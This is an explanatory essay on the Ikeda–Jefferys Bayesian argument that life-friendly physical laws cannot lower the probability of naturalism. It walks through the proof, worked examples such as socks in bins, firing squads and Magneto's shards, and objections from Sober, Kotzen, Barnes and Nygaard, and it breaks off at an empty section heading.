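# The Ikeda–Jefferys argument that fine-tuning does not support design

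## The fine-tuning argument and the paper written against it

The Ikeda–Jefferys argument is a reply to the fine-tuning argument, one of the main modern arguments for the existence of God. The statistician Michael Ikeda and the astronomer William Jefferys claim that, for anyone who already knows that life exists, learning that the laws and constants of physics permit life cannot lower the probability of naturalism, the view that natural law alone governs the universe. Learning this may raise that probability, and they claim their argument holds however rare life-permitting laws are among the possible ones.

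### Fine-tuning in physics

The equations of physics contain numbers, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces, that physicists have to measure because no present theory predicts them. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, counts at least 26 of these parameters in the standard model of particle physics, not including those from gravity and cosmology. For several of these numbers, a different value seems to give a universe without stars or without chemistry. Fine-tuning is the claim that only a very small share of the possible laws and constants would allow life, and the term does not imply that anybody tuned them.

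The usual example of fine-tuning is the cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space. A simple theoretical estimate of it is about 122 orders of magnitude above the observed value. If the constant were much larger, the expansion of the universe would carry matter apart before gravity could gather it into galaxies. Adams puts the limit at about 200 times the observed value, with everything else held fixed. In *Testing the Multiverse*, Barnes (2017) finds that the permitted values occupy at most one part in 10^110 of the range over which current theories are well defined.

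Adams also shows how much the limit depends on holding everything else fixed. If the early universe had been lumpier, galaxies would have formed sooner, and the cosmological constant could then be about 10^11 times its observed value. That is only about one part in 10^111 of a theoretical range that extends to 10^122 times the observed value. But this fraction assumes that equal stretches of the range are equally probable, and counting in orders of magnitude would give a very different result.

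A second example is the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. If it were somewhat weaker, deuterium (one proton bound to one neutron) would fall apart. If it were somewhat stronger, pairs of protons would stick together. Adams estimates the range between these two thresholds at about 10 percent, but neither change would necessarily rule out life, since he finds workable universes beyond both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, changes of about 50 percent would be more clearly hostile to life. With a force that much stronger, almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe, and with one that much weaker, few elements besides hydrogen would exist. Much smaller changes would keep stars from making large amounts of both carbon and oxygen.

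Physicists dispute how far fine-tuning extends. Adams calls the universe "surprisingly resilient" to changes in its parameters, and the physicist Victor Stenger complained that the usual estimates vary one constant at a time, a charge Barnes denies. *Fundamental constants* (2024), a review of the field, stresses how hard large changes are to assess. Even if the life-permitting range is narrow, calling life-permitting constants improbable requires a probability distribution over the possible values, and Adams concedes that nobody has one. Ikeda and Jefferys share some of these doubts but do not rely on them. They grant the fine-tuning claim and argue that the inference to a designer fails anyway.

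### Bayes' theorem and the case for a designer

Both sides use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The notation P(A | B) means the probability of A given that B is true. *Fine-Tuning and Probability* (Nygaard, 2019) illustrates the rule with two dice, one red and one blue. Someone throws the dice out of sight and reports a total of 8. What is the probability that the red die shows an odd number?

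Before the report the odds were even, 1 to 1. There are 18 equally likely throws in which the red die is odd, and 2 of them total 8. There are 18 in which it is even, and 3 of them total 8. So the report is two-thirds as probable if the red die is odd as it is if the die is even, and the odds shift in the same proportion, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 3. The probability of an odd red die is now 2/5. For two rival hypotheses H1 and H2 and evidence E, the general rule is:

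P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The last ratio is the prior odds, the odds before the evidence. The middle ratio is the Bayes factor, which was 2/3 for the dice. Their product is the posterior odds, on the left. A Bayes factor above 1 favours H1 and one below 1 favours H2. It doesn't matter if the evidence is very improbable on both hypotheses, because only the ratio enters the calculation.

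Each of these probabilities also depends on background information, which is what one takes as known before weighing the evidence. In the dice example, this includes the fact that the dice are fair. If the background already includes the total of 8, one cannot use that total again as evidence about the red die.

The standard fine-tuning argument applies the rule to the universe. The evidence is that the constants are right for life, and the rival hypotheses are that there is a cosmic designer and that there is none. If there is none, nothing steers the constants into the narrow range that life needs, so the evidence has a probability close to zero. If there is a designer, the evidence is much less surprising, since such a being might well want living things to exist. The philosopher Richard Swinburne considers it reasonably likely that God, as theists have traditionally understood him, would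 create an orderly world in which beings like us could live. The Bayes factor therefore hugely favours a designer. Someone who started out nearly certain that there is no designer could remain unconvinced, but the factor would outweigh any ordinary degree of doubt.

Defenders of the argument do not need a confident view of what a designer would do. The philosopher Michael Rota points out that a probability as low as one in a billion for life-friendly conditions, given a designer, would be enough. If the probability without a designer were one in 10^50, a figure chosen only for illustration, the evidence would multiply the odds of a designer by 10^41.

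### The weak anthropic principle

The reply to this argument takes its main premise from cosmology. In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), Brandon Carter, then a physicist at Cambridge, introduced the anthropic principle, the principle that what we can expect to observe is "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". He had presented the paper at an astronomical symposium in 1973, according to Ellis's *Editorial note* (2011) to a reprint. Carter was reacting against overextending Copernicus's lesson. He agreed that we should not assume we occupy the centre of the universe, but denied that this makes our position in no way special.

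Carter illustrated the principle with an example from the physicist Robert Dicke. In natural units, the expansion rate of the universe is close to the reciprocal of a huge number that also appears in the physics of stars. Coincidences of this kind had led Paul Dirac and Pascual Jordan to theories in which the strength of gravity changes over time. Dicke explained this one with ordinary physics. The expansion rate reflects the age of the universe, and observers can exist only within a limited range of ages. Very early on, stars have not yet made the heavy elements that life seems to require, and very late, few stars still give out much energy. Observers should therefore expect to find a universe about as old as a typical star's lifetime, which depends on the same huge number.

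This is an observation selection effect, a bias in what can be observed that arises because certain conditions must hold for an observer to exist. A telephone survey has a similar selection bias, since it reaches only people who have telephones and so cannot show how common telephones are. The philosopher Elliott Sober bases an objection to the fine-tuning argument on the observation selection effect.

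Carter distinguished a weak principle, about our location in the universe, from a strong one, about the universe as a whole and its fundamental parameters. Ikeda and Jefferys say that they use only the weak principle, but their argument needs a premise about laws and constants: if a universe contains life and natural law alone governs it, then its laws must allow life. Under Carter's distinction, that premise falls under the strong principle. The label makes little difference to the reasoning, because the premise is true by definition. Nygaard, who thinks the Ikeda–Jefferys result is of little use against the fine-tuning argument, accepts the premise without reservation. Other uses of the principle are less secure. Azhar and Linnemann (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle* that Carter's phrase "our presence as observers" has no unique interpretation. Ikeda and Jefferys mostly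 avoid that problem, since their premise refers to life and leaves open what counts as an observer.

### Ross, Ikeda and Jefferys

The essay's target was Hugh Ross, a Christian writer with a doctorate in astronomy who had done postdoctoral research on quasars. In his own essay on design and the anthropic principle, Ross argued that the "coincidental" values of the constants point to a designer who transcends the physical universe. He restated the case in *Design Evidences in the Cosmos* (1998), which lists 34 features of the universe, from the strong nuclear force to the cosmological constant, and the harm he expects if each were larger or smaller.

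The same article ends by estimating a probability of about 10^-99 that 75 conditions for life would all be met "without divine design". The estimate covers galaxies, stars, planets and moons in the present universe, down to the sulphur in a planet's soil, and takes the physical constants as given. The article gives no such figure for the constants themselves. Ikeda and Jefferys argued against the cosmic version of the argument, which holds that the constants had to fall within so small a range that chance cannot plausibly account for them.

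Ikeda, who worked at the United States Census Bureau, first posted a proof to talk.origins, a newsgroup for debating evolution and creationism. Jefferys was an astronomer at the University of Texas. In 1997 they published a simplified version of the proof on the web in a joint essay, "The Anthropic Principle Does Not Support Supernaturalism". They later added to the essay in response to critics. In 2001 they replied to David Kwon, a Berkeley graduate student who had posted a claimed refutation, and in 2006 they answered an anonymous correspondent who doubted that they were entitled to treat the existence of life as background information.

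Martin and Monnier (2006) republished the essay in *The Improbability of God*. They placed it among the "teleological arguments against the existence of God", directly after *The Anthropic Coincidences*, in which Stenger offers a natural explanation for the apparent tuning. The heading fits the essay only loosely. Ikeda and Jefferys do argue that life-friendly laws can count in favour of naturalism, but in the reply to Kwon they say their aim is to check whether one particular argument is sound. They write that a theist can and should reject a flawed proof of God's existence, much as mathematicians who believed Fermat's last theorem rejected flawed proofs of it.

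### What L, F and N mean

Three statements carry the reasoning:

- L: the universe exists and contains life.
- F: the universe is life-friendly, meaning that its laws and constants allow life to exist without supernatural help.
- N: natural law alone governs the universe.

The denial of N, written not-N, is supernaturalism, and a divine designer is one form of it. Ikeda and Jefferys treat L as known from the start. N and not-N are the hypotheses under test, each with a probability above zero, and F is the new information. Fine-tuning is the claim that the probability P(F | N) is far below 1.

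"Life-friendly" is the term most likely to mislead, because it suggests a universe where living things do well. F requires only that life could arise and survive in a universe by natural means, so a universe that is life-friendly in the essay's sense may never contain life. F is also compatible with the existence of a God. It would be true whether a deity set up life-friendly laws and then left them alone or intervened constantly, as long as life could have arisen and survived without the interventions.

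F can also be false in a universe full of life. A sufficiently powerful deity could keep creatures alive under laws that would otherwise kill them or prevent them from arising. Ikeda and Jefferys offer Paradise as an example, and suggest that believers would hardly want to say that God could not or would not make such a place. Under naturalism no deity sustains life, so a universe that contains life must be life-friendly (P(F | N, L) = 1). A universe that contains life may therefore be natural and life-friendly, supernatural and life-friendly, or supernatural and hostile to any life that its deity does not sustain.

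## What Ikeda and Jefferys prove

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Ikeda and Jefferys begin with what they see as a mistake in Ross's version of the argument. Ross starts from the fine-tuning claim that P(F | N) is small. On their reading, he then concludes that P(N | F) is small too, meaning that naturalism is improbable given that the universe is life-friendly. But P(F | N) can be close to 0 while P(N | F) is close to 1.

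In their poker example, A is "I am holding a royal flush" and B is "I will win this hand". Almost all winning hands are weaker than a royal flush, so P(A | B) is close to 0. A player who holds a royal flush is virtually certain to win, so P(B | A) is close to 1. Anyone who confused the two probabilities would expect a player with a royal flush to lose.

Careful defenders of fine-tuning don't reason this way. In *Missing the point on Fine-Tuning* (2013), the blogger Miller checked how the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, states the argument. The institute's version validly compares the two hypotheses. If P(F | N) is below P(F | not-N), then P(N | F) must be below P(N).

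Ikeda and Jefferys received a similar version in an email from a reader, Richard Harter, and they reject it on two grounds. First, they argue that nobody knows how likely a supernatural being would be to make a life-friendly universe. They suggest that a "dilettante deity" might never get around to making any universe. Second, the comparison leaves out L, even though we know that the universe contains life. They hold that a sound inference has to use all the relevant information we have, so every probability in the argument should be conditional on L. Their theorem depends on this step.

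### The theorem

With L as background information, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(N | F, L) = P(F | N, L) × P(N | L) / P(F | L)

Since P(F | N, L) = 1, that term drops out:

P(N | F, L) = P(N | L) / P(F | L)

P(F | L) is a probability, so it is at most 1. It is also above zero, because naturalism has some probability given L and would make F certain. Dividing a positive number by something between 0 and 1 cannot make it smaller, so:

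P(N | F, L) ≥ P(N | L)

So learning F cannot lower the probability of naturalism, and it raises that probability unless F was already certain given L. The size of P(F | N) makes no difference because P(F | N) does not appear in the derivation.

Nygaard reaches the same result by counting the three kinds of universe that can contain life: natural and life-friendly, supernatural and life-friendly, and supernatural and hostile. Learning F rules out only the third kind. If all three were equally probable beforehand, the probability of naturalism rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

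In the same example, the probability of a supernatural, life-friendly universe also rises from 1/3 to 1/2, because the two remaining kinds of universe keep their relative odds. If a life-friendly universe with a deity had been a million times as probable as one without, it would still be a million times as probable after we learned F. All of naturalism's gain comes from ruling out universes in which a deity keeps creatures alive in spite of the laws. The theorem therefore doesn't count against a designer who was always going to work through life-friendly laws.

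### How much naturalism gains

The size of the gain depends on how probable those hostile universes were. Let q stand for P(F | not-N, L), the probability that a universe with life is life-friendly if supernaturalism is true. Given L, F is certain under naturalism and has probability q under supernaturalism, so:

P(F | L) = P(N | L) + q × P(not-N | L)

Substituting this into the theorem and dividing top and bottom by P(N | L) gives:

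P(N | F, L) = 1 / (1 + Cq)

C is P(not-N | L) / P(N | L), the odds of supernaturalism against naturalism for someone who knows that life exists but has not yet learned F. In Nygaard's example C is 2 and q is 1/2, so the probability of naturalism after learning F is 1/2, as before. The table shows this probability for two other values of C.

| q | C = 1 (even odds) | C = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
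| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Learning F multiplies the odds of naturalism by 1/q, which is 100 if q is 0.01. That would turn even odds into near certainty, but someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against naturalism would still think it improbable.

Ikeda and Jefferys allow any starting odds that do not rule out one side in advance. They also think that q is very small for a powerful deity whose purposes nobody knows, and they conclude that F supports naturalism "overwhelmingly" against such a deity. Nygaard, who is more cautious, points out that the theorem does not determine the size of the increase and that any value for q depends on speculation about what supernatural universes would be like.

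When q is exactly 1, learning F changes nothing. Ikeda and Jefferys see this as a way out with a serious drawback for the supernaturalist, since it means that life arose through an agent whom no observer could tell apart from natural law. They add that this holds only as far as F is concerned. The qualification matters because two hypotheses can both make F certain in any universe with life and still give enormously different probabilities that life would exist.

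### Dividing supernaturalism among many gods

Ikeda and Jefferys give a further reason for favouring naturalism. Not-N is a composite hypothesis, true if any one of a great many deities made the universe. Their candidates include Zeus, the trickster Coyote of Native American tradition, the Zoroastrian pair Ahura Mazda and Ahriman, and gods that no one on Earth has thought of. The probability of not-N is divided among all these deities. Naturalism, they say, is a simple hypothesis, so its probability is undivided. Unless one deity starts out much more probable than the rest, naturalism will therefore end up far more probable than any particular deity, even one who was certain to choose life-friendly laws.

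This is correct about each deity, but it does not change the probability of supernaturalism as a whole. Suppose that N and not-N each have a probability of 0.5 given L, and that 1,000 equally probable deities share the 0.5 for not-N. Each deity then has a probability of 0.0005, and naturalism is 1,000 times as probable as any one of them. But the probability that one of them made the universe is still 0.5. If all 1,000 would put life only in life-friendly universes, that probability remains 0.5 after we learn F.

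Now suppose that 500 of them would put life only in life-friendly universes and the other 500 only in hostile ones. Learning F eliminates the second 500, and the probability of naturalism rises to 0.67. The table has the same figure for q = 0.5, because q is the average of P(F | deity, L) over all the deities, weighted by how probable each one is. For a given q, the number of deities does not affect the odds between N and not-N. Ikeda and Jefferys write out the sum over deities and remark that it may be difficult to calculate in practice.

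The division does matter to people who defend a particular god, as Ross does. Nygaard uses a similar point against the philosopher Robin Collins, who defines theism as the existence of a creator with five further attributes, including omnipotence and perfect freedom. In 31 other combinations, the creator lacks at least one of the five. If fine-tuning shows that there is a creator, each logically possible combination gets some share of the resulting probability. One of Nygaard's candidates is a programmer with none of the five attributes who is running our universe as a simulation.

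It is also doubtful that naturalism is simple in the relevant sense. Barnes calls it "non-informative", a statistician's term for a hypothesis that gives no reason to prefer one outcome to another. In his view, naturalism gives no reason to expect any particular set of final laws, so it has to allow for every way that a physical world could consistently be. One could therefore divide N among possible laws, just as Ikeda and Jefferys divide not-N among possible gods, and each set of laws would get a minute share of the probability. That would not make naturalism as a whole less probable either. Every set of laws that produces life unaided makes F true, so P(F | N, L) is still 1 and the theorem is unaffected. But we learn little about whether any god exists by comparing undivided naturalism with one god out of a thousand.

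### Can F and not-F both count against naturalism?

Ikeda and Jefferys also accuse the intelligent design movement of trying to use both F and not-F as evidence against naturalism. They read some of the movement's arguments as attempts to show not-F, that life could not have arisen by natural means. Their example is the biochemist Michael Behe's argument from "irreducible complexity". A system is irreducibly complex if removing any one part, without altering the others, destroys its original function. Ikeda and Jefferys think an argument for not-F at least has the right form, since life under laws hostile to it would refute naturalism. The anthropic argument, however, treats F as evidence against naturalism.

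The two claims cannot both be right. Before we find out whether F is true, the probability of naturalism is an average of what it would be in each case:

P(N | L) = P(N | F, L) × P(F | L) + P(N | not-F, L) × P(not-F | L)

The weights, P(F | L) and P(not-F | L), add to 1. An average cannot be larger than both of the numbers being averaged, so F and not-F cannot both lower the probability of naturalism. With Nygaard's figures, learning F would raise that probability from 1/3 to 1/2, and learning not-F would lower it to 0. The weighted average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0, which is 1/3 again. Because not-F would refute naturalism, F has to raise its probability at least slightly for anyone who gave not-F a nonzero probability. Ikeda and Jefferys advise the intelligent design movement to drop the anthropic argument and concentrate on showing not-F, though they expect that to fail too.

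The accusation fits Behe poorly, because he seems to claim only that natural origins are improbable. He writes that it is essentially impossible in science to show that something "could not possibly" have happened, and asks instead which biological systems seem unlikely to have formed in small steps. *Irreducible Complexity*, a University of Utah page critical of him, quotes a 1996 speech in which he said that irreducible complexity does not rule out a gradual route to a system. William Dembski, in *Evolution's Logic of Credulity* (2002), also maintains that Behe never denied that such routes are logically possible.

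F concerns only what is possible, so one can consistently hold that the laws permit life and that the life we see is very unlikely to have developed without help. A claim about particular biochemical systems also leaves open whether simpler life could have developed on its own. Ikeda and Jefferys answered this objection in 2001. They still read Behe as claiming impossibility, but said that arguing from F would be a mistake even if they had misread him. They are right about F, since the theorem does not depend on Behe's beliefs. But the charge of inconsistency applies only to people who actually argue for not-F.

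Nygaard doubts that even those people are being inconsistent. Someone who believes not-F might grant F for the sake of argument, without believing it, and say that not-F refutes naturalism and that fine-tuning makes it improbable if F is true. But by the same averaging, if naturalism is improbable given F and impossible given not-F, it must already have been improbable given L alone, before anyone asked whether the laws were life-friendly.

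Many defenders of fine-tuning might welcome that conclusion. Miller calls the theorem "basically incontrovertible" but thinks it misses their point. Miller says these defenders compare P(N | F, L) with P(N), the probability of naturalism before even the existence of life is considered. Ikeda and Jefferys compare P(N | F, L) with P(N | L).

Miller illustrates the difference with two bins of socks and gloves. Bin A, which stands for supernaturalism, holds 9,000 green socks, 1,000 red socks and 10,000 gloves. Bin B, which stands for naturalism, holds 100 green socks and 19,900 gloves. A sock represents a universe with life, and a green sock represents one that is also life-friendly. Suppose someone draws one of the 40,000 items at random. The probability that it came from bin B is initially 50 percent. If we learn that the item is a sock, the probability drops to just under 1 percent. If we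 then learn that the sock is green, the probability rises to about 1.1 percent.

The last step is an instance of the Ikeda–Jefferys theorem. For someone who already knew about the sock, its being green favours bin B. But bin B is still far less probable than it was at the start. A red sock would have ruled it out, so bin B ends below 50 percent whichever colour turns up, and this does not violate the averaging rule. The quantities in the example are invented, and Miller accepts that nobody knows what the supernatural bin contains. Miller also thinks that the fine-tuning argument fails for other reasons. Ikeda and Jefferys would reply to the comparison with P(N) that nobody is ever unaware of the sock, since anyone able to consider the question already knows that life exists.

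## Whether the existence of life counts as evidence

### Where life enters the calculation

A single identity covers both Miller's comparison and the one that Ikeda and Jefferys make. Applying Bayes' theorem first to L and then to F gives the final odds of naturalism as a product of three ratios:

P(N | F, L) / P(not-N | F, L) = [P(N) / P(not-N)] × [P(L | N) / P(L | not-N)] × [P(F | N, L) / P(F | not-N, L)]

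The first term is the prior odds. The second, the life factor, compares how probable life is on the two hypotheses. The third, the friendliness factor, compares how probable life-friendly laws are on each hypothesis, given that life exists. The theorem concerns only the friendliness factor, which equals 1/q and so is never below 1. Critics of Ikeda and Jefferys say that the argument for design rests on the life factor, which may be very small.

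The life factor can favor supernaturalism while the friendliness factor favors naturalism, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that N and not-N start out equally probable, and that life has a probability of one in a million under naturalism. Under supernaturalism, suppose the probability is 0.1 that the universe is life-friendly and contains life, and 0.1 that it is hostile and contains life. The life factor is then 0.000001 / 0.2, or 1/200,000, and the friendliness factor is 1 / 0.5, or 2.

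| What we know | Odds of N to not-N | Probability of N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither L nor F | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| L | 1 to 200,000 | about 5 in a million |
| L and F | 1 to 100,000 | about 10 in a million |

Learning F doubles the probability of naturalism, just as the theorem allows, and naturalism is still a hopeless outsider.

Fine-tuning matters to the life factor even though P(F | N) drops out of the theorem. Under naturalism, life requires life-friendly laws, so P(L | N) cannot be larger than P(F | N). If P(F | N) is tiny, so is P(L | N). Bradley (2012), in *Weisberg on Design*, defends an argument of this kind, in which life supports design, but only given fine-tuning. A small P(L | N) is not enough on its own to support design, because the life factor would be 1 if a supernatural being were just as unlikely to produce life.

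### Why Ikeda and Jefferys start from life

Ikeda and Jefferys accept the identity, which is ordinary probability theory, but they object to starting from P(N), since every reasoner already knows L. Not every reasoner knows F. They think that some physicists have known it since about 1950 at the earliest, and that most schoolchildren still don't. So they ask what to think about God on learning that the universe is life-friendly, not on learning that one is alive.

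Kwon tried to refute this position. He started from the fine-tuning claim that P(F | N) is tiny, which implies that P(N, F, L), the probability that the universe is natural, life-friendly and inhabited, is also tiny. He concluded that naturalism is improbable given F and L unless P(not-N, F, L) is tiny too. He said that supposing it is tiny means assuming from the outset that theism is virtually impossible.

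Ikeda and Jefferys replied in 2001 that only the ratio of P(N, F, L) to P(not-N, F, L) matters, not the size of P(N, F, L) itself. By their theorem, that ratio is at least as large as the odds of naturalism given L alone. Someone who is neutral about naturalism given L should therefore still consider it at least as likely as not after learning F. They also proved that, for such a person, fine-tuning implies a tiny P(not-N, F, L), so this need not be assumed separately.

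To prove this, let P(F | N) be one in a million. A natural universe with life must be life-friendly, so P(N, L) is at most one in a million. If someone is neutral between N and not-N given L, P(N, L) is half of P(L), so P(L) is at most two in a million. P(not-N, F, L) is at most the other half of P(L), so it is also at most one in a million.

The algebra is right, and Kwon's inference had a gap. But by the identity, anyone who is neutral given L, with even odds, is committed to prior odds that exactly cancel the life factor. With the likelihoods in the table's example, those prior odds are 200,000 to 1 in favour of naturalism.

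Ikeda and Jefferys saw this, and in another note from 2001 they list what could make P(not-N, F, L) so small. The deity might be very unlikely to make a life-friendly universe, or might make one and leave it lifeless, or supernaturalism might be very improbable before L is taken into account. They accept working backwards from neutrality given L to a low P(not-N), and they call this the only legitimate way to arrive at that number.

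Probability theory doesn't require this approach. A person's probabilities must be consistent, but they can be settled in any order. Someone with firm views about P(N) and about what a deity would do can run the calculation forwards and end up at 5 in a million. Kwon was wrong to say that naturalists must assume their conclusion, but a supernaturalist doesn't have to be neutral given L either.

Sober defends a stricter version of the same idea, using an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a large fish in a lake and takes it as evidence that most fish in the lake are large, then notices that the holes in the net are too big to hold a small one. With that net, the catch would have been a large fish whatever the lake contained. Sober thinks the same reasoning applies to the constants. Given that we are here to look, we were bound to find constants that permit life, whether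 design or chance set them. Both likelihoods equal 1, so the observation favours neither side.

Ikeda and Jefferys welcomed Sober's discussion but thought one of his conditions was too strong, and that weakening it gave a stronger result. In their version, a deity might keep observers alive under hostile laws, so the likelihood on supernaturalism can be below 1 and F can favour naturalism. In Sober's version, the friendliness factor is always exactly 1. Both versions leave out the life factor, and most of the objections are to that omission.

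### Firing squads and metal shards

The philosopher John Leslie supplied the standard counterexample. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and the marksmen all fire and miss. The prisoner could reason that he was bound to find himself alive, since if he were dead he would observe nothing, and conclude that his survival gives him no reason to think they missed on purpose. Almost everybody thinks this reasoning is mistaken.

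Palonen (2009), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, makes the mistake easier to see. In this version, the prisoner is blindfolded and can't hear anything. He knows that he has just survived an execution by one of two squads, one with two marksmen and the other with a thousand. If each marksman independently misses one shot in ten (a figure added here for illustration), his chance of surviving is 1 in 100 with the small squad and 1 in 10^1000 with the large one, so he should be all but certain that he faced the small squad. But if he treats his survival as given, both likelihoods become 1 and he can't tell which squad he faced.

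Jonathan Weisberg's *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) traces the error to a confusion about what belongs in the background knowledge. Weisberg thinks the prisoner may take for granted that if he observes anything, he will observe that he is alive. The selection effect supports only this conditional, not the assumption that he will observe something, which was very much in doubt when the guns fired. Ikeda and Jefferys's anthropic premise, that a natural universe with life must be life-friendly, is likewise a conditional, and one can accept it without including L itself in the background knowledge.

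Sober's 2009 article distinguishes the prisoner's case from fine-tuning. The prisoner was alive before the shots, but that did not guarantee he would be alive afterwards, so he learns something from surviving. In the fine-tuning argument as Sober understands it, the constants keep the same values for as long as the universe lasts, and no observer existed before they had those values. He grants that if chance could switch the constants between right and wrong values from moment to moment, design would arguably have the higher likelihood.

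A case in Kotzen's *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012) weakens this reply. In it, just after fertilisation, doctors put the egg that was to become you in a petri dish, then either stored it carefully or threw it around the lab. You observed nothing before the danger, yet your being here now seems to be good evidence that they stored it carefully. Kotzen also dislikes that Sober's rule allows only a bystander to treat the prisoner's survival as evidence, even though the prisoner observes it too.

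Barnes challenges the Ikeda–Jefferys theorem with a story that Nygaard retells. You are sitting on a porch with your grandfather, who says he is Magneto, the comic-book character who controls metal with his mind. He lifts a set of keys into the air, but you aren't convinced. Then a nearby explosion hurls several tons of sharp metal at the house. The shards cover the whole wall except for two silhouettes, yours and his. Let L be that you are alive, F that every shard missed you, and N that the shards flew in the ordinary way. If F is certain given N and L, the theorem implies that the silhouettes cannot make ordinary flight any less probable, which Barnes considers absurd.

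Nygaard answers that it is true and harmless. A shard in the foot would not kill anyone, so he first changes the story by coating the shards with a poison that is fatal on contact. This makes F certain given N and L. But ordinary flight was already extremely improbable once you knew that you had survived, and learning about the silhouettes leaves that probability unchanged or raises it very slightly. Aliens or magic shard-repellent dust would explain your survival as well as Magneto would, so the choice among these hypotheses depends on their prior probabilities.

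Nygaard's answer preserves the theorem but concedes the critics' point. Ordinary flight is improbable given L because survival was strong evidence against it, and Ikeda and Jefferys leave out the factor that contains this evidence. The answer would not work if you were entitled to be neutral between ordinary flight and Magneto after surviving.

### When background facts are evidence

According to Kotzen, it seems right to hold the net fixed in Eddington's story but wrong to hold survival fixed in Leslie's because survival depends on the hypotheses and the net does not. The size of the net's holes normally has nothing to do with the fish in the lake, but Kotzen changes the story so that it does. A research assistant knows which size of fish is in the majority and wants you to catch one of those, so he hands you a net with large holes only if most of the fish are large. Catching a large fish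 then adds no further evidence, since that net could hold no other kind, but being handed the net is excellent evidence that most of the fish are large.

Kotzen therefore proposes treating background information I as one more piece of evidence. He compares two hypotheses by calculating P(E | H, I) × P(I | H) for each. If E is F and I is L, the ratio of these products is the friendliness factor times the life factor. Kotzen's own I is that he is around to make observations, which is more specific than L, but the structure is the same. When I is independent of the hypotheses, P(I | H) cancels, so holding I fixed doesn't change the comparison.

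Kotzen agrees that once we know I, E may be no further evidence for design. He is concerned with whether we should be more confident of design after taking both into account, regardless of which one provides the support. On that view, the theorem and the argument for design are compatible.

His proposal also avoids a problem about what counts as background. If we must hold fixed everything we know about how we got the evidence, we should hold fixed that the net came up with a large fish in it. The catch then has a probability of 1 on every hypothesis, and nothing could ever be evidence for anything. Ikeda and Jefferys avoid this by counting as background only what a person knew before learning F. That rule is workable, but unlike Kotzen's products, it makes the answer depend on the order in which a person learns things.

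Palonen reaches the same verdict and directs it at Ikeda and Jefferys as well as Sober. Palonen shows that a comparison of hypotheses can leave out the probability of the observation only if the observation is independent of the hypotheses. In fine-tuning, the observation results from whichever hypothesis is true, so it belongs with the data. Nygaard replies that Palonen's complaint applies to people who use the existence of life to explain fine-tuning, which Ikeda and Jefferys do not do. This reply seems to miss the point, because Palonen objects to a missing factor in the calculation, and that objection applies whether or not anyone offers life as an explanation.

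Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, prefers to base the argument on the unexpected finding that only a very narrow range of constants permits life, rather than on the existence of life itself. Our own existence did not guarantee that finding.

The objection about independence seems to me the decisive one, and it is hard to see how Ikeda and Jefferys could answer it.

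In another respect, however, the firing squad analogy makes the argument for design look stronger than it is. We know how often marksmen miss and that people sometimes stage executions, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how often deities produce life. The critics have therefore shown that the life factor belongs in the calculation, but not how large it is.

### Evidence that everyone already has

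The correspondent who wrote to Ikeda and Jefferys in 2006 raised what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which goes back to Clark Glymour. Astronomers knew about a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists count it as support for the theory. But if we already know the evidence E, it seems that P(E) is 1 and that P(E | T) is 1 for any theory T. Bayes' theorem then gives P(T | E) = P(T), so the anomaly does not support general relativity. The correspondent concluded that "use everything you know" cannot be the whole justification for holding L fixed, since the rule sometimes leads to absurd results.

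Ikeda and Jefferys answered that P(E) is an average of E's probabilities under the rival theories, weighted by how probable each theory is, and not the probability that someone has observed E. It stays the same whether or not anyone has looked. Suppose that general relativity and Newtonian physics each have a prior probability of 1/2, and that the anomaly is certain under the first and impossible under the second. P(E) is then 1/2, and the probability of general relativity rises from 1/2 to 1, however old the observation is.

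This is a reasonable answer, but it applies just as well to life. P(L) is an average over N and not-N, and in the example with invented numbers it is about 0.1. Conditioning on L, by the same method that Ikeda and Jefferys use for Mercury, then lowers the probability of naturalism from 0.5 to about 5 in a million. Everyone has always known L, but on their own account it doesn't matter when we learn a fact.

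Ikeda and Jefferys can avoid contradicting themselves by saying that life is evidence, but that P(N | L) already includes it and it must not be counted again. The identity is consistent with this rule, because the friendliness factor is conditional on L. But then P(N | L) is the result of weighing life as evidence, and anyone who starts from it still needs to explain how they weighed it.

Ikeda and Jefferys also tried to prove that one must hold L fixed. Since L is true, they argue, P(not-L) is 0, and so P(F | N) must equal P(F | N, L), which is 1. This conflicts with their answer about Mercury, where knowing that E had happened did not make P(E) equal to 1. It also contradicts the fine-tuning claim, which they grant elsewhere and which puts P(F | N) far below 1. A charitable reader could treat every probability in the passage as implicitly conditional on L, but then the proof assumes its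 conclusion.

Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, takes the problem more seriously. The philosopher Colin Howson proposed one solution, which uses an "ur-probability", the probability a person would give a hypothesis if they did not know the evidence in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applying this to the fine-tuning argument means setting aside our knowledge that life exists and then asking how probable life would be.

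It is unclear what someone who didn't know that life exists would think about God, since they wouldn't know that they themselves exist. Fumagalli notes Monton's suggestion that such a person could still rely on arguments that don't presuppose a life-permitting universe, such as the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God alone. Monton presents what he considers the strongest probabilistic version of the fine-tuning argument, but finds that a person can hold reasonable opinions under which it does not raise the probability that God exists.

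Kotzen uses objective likelihoods, so he doesn't have to imagine not knowing that life exists. If you have long known that Mary won the lottery three times in a row, you can still see that this was much more probable if someone rigged the lottery for her. We know the odds of a lottery but have no such figure for the laws of physics, so even people who accept life as evidence can disagree about how strong that evidence is.

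### Life as evidence for many universes

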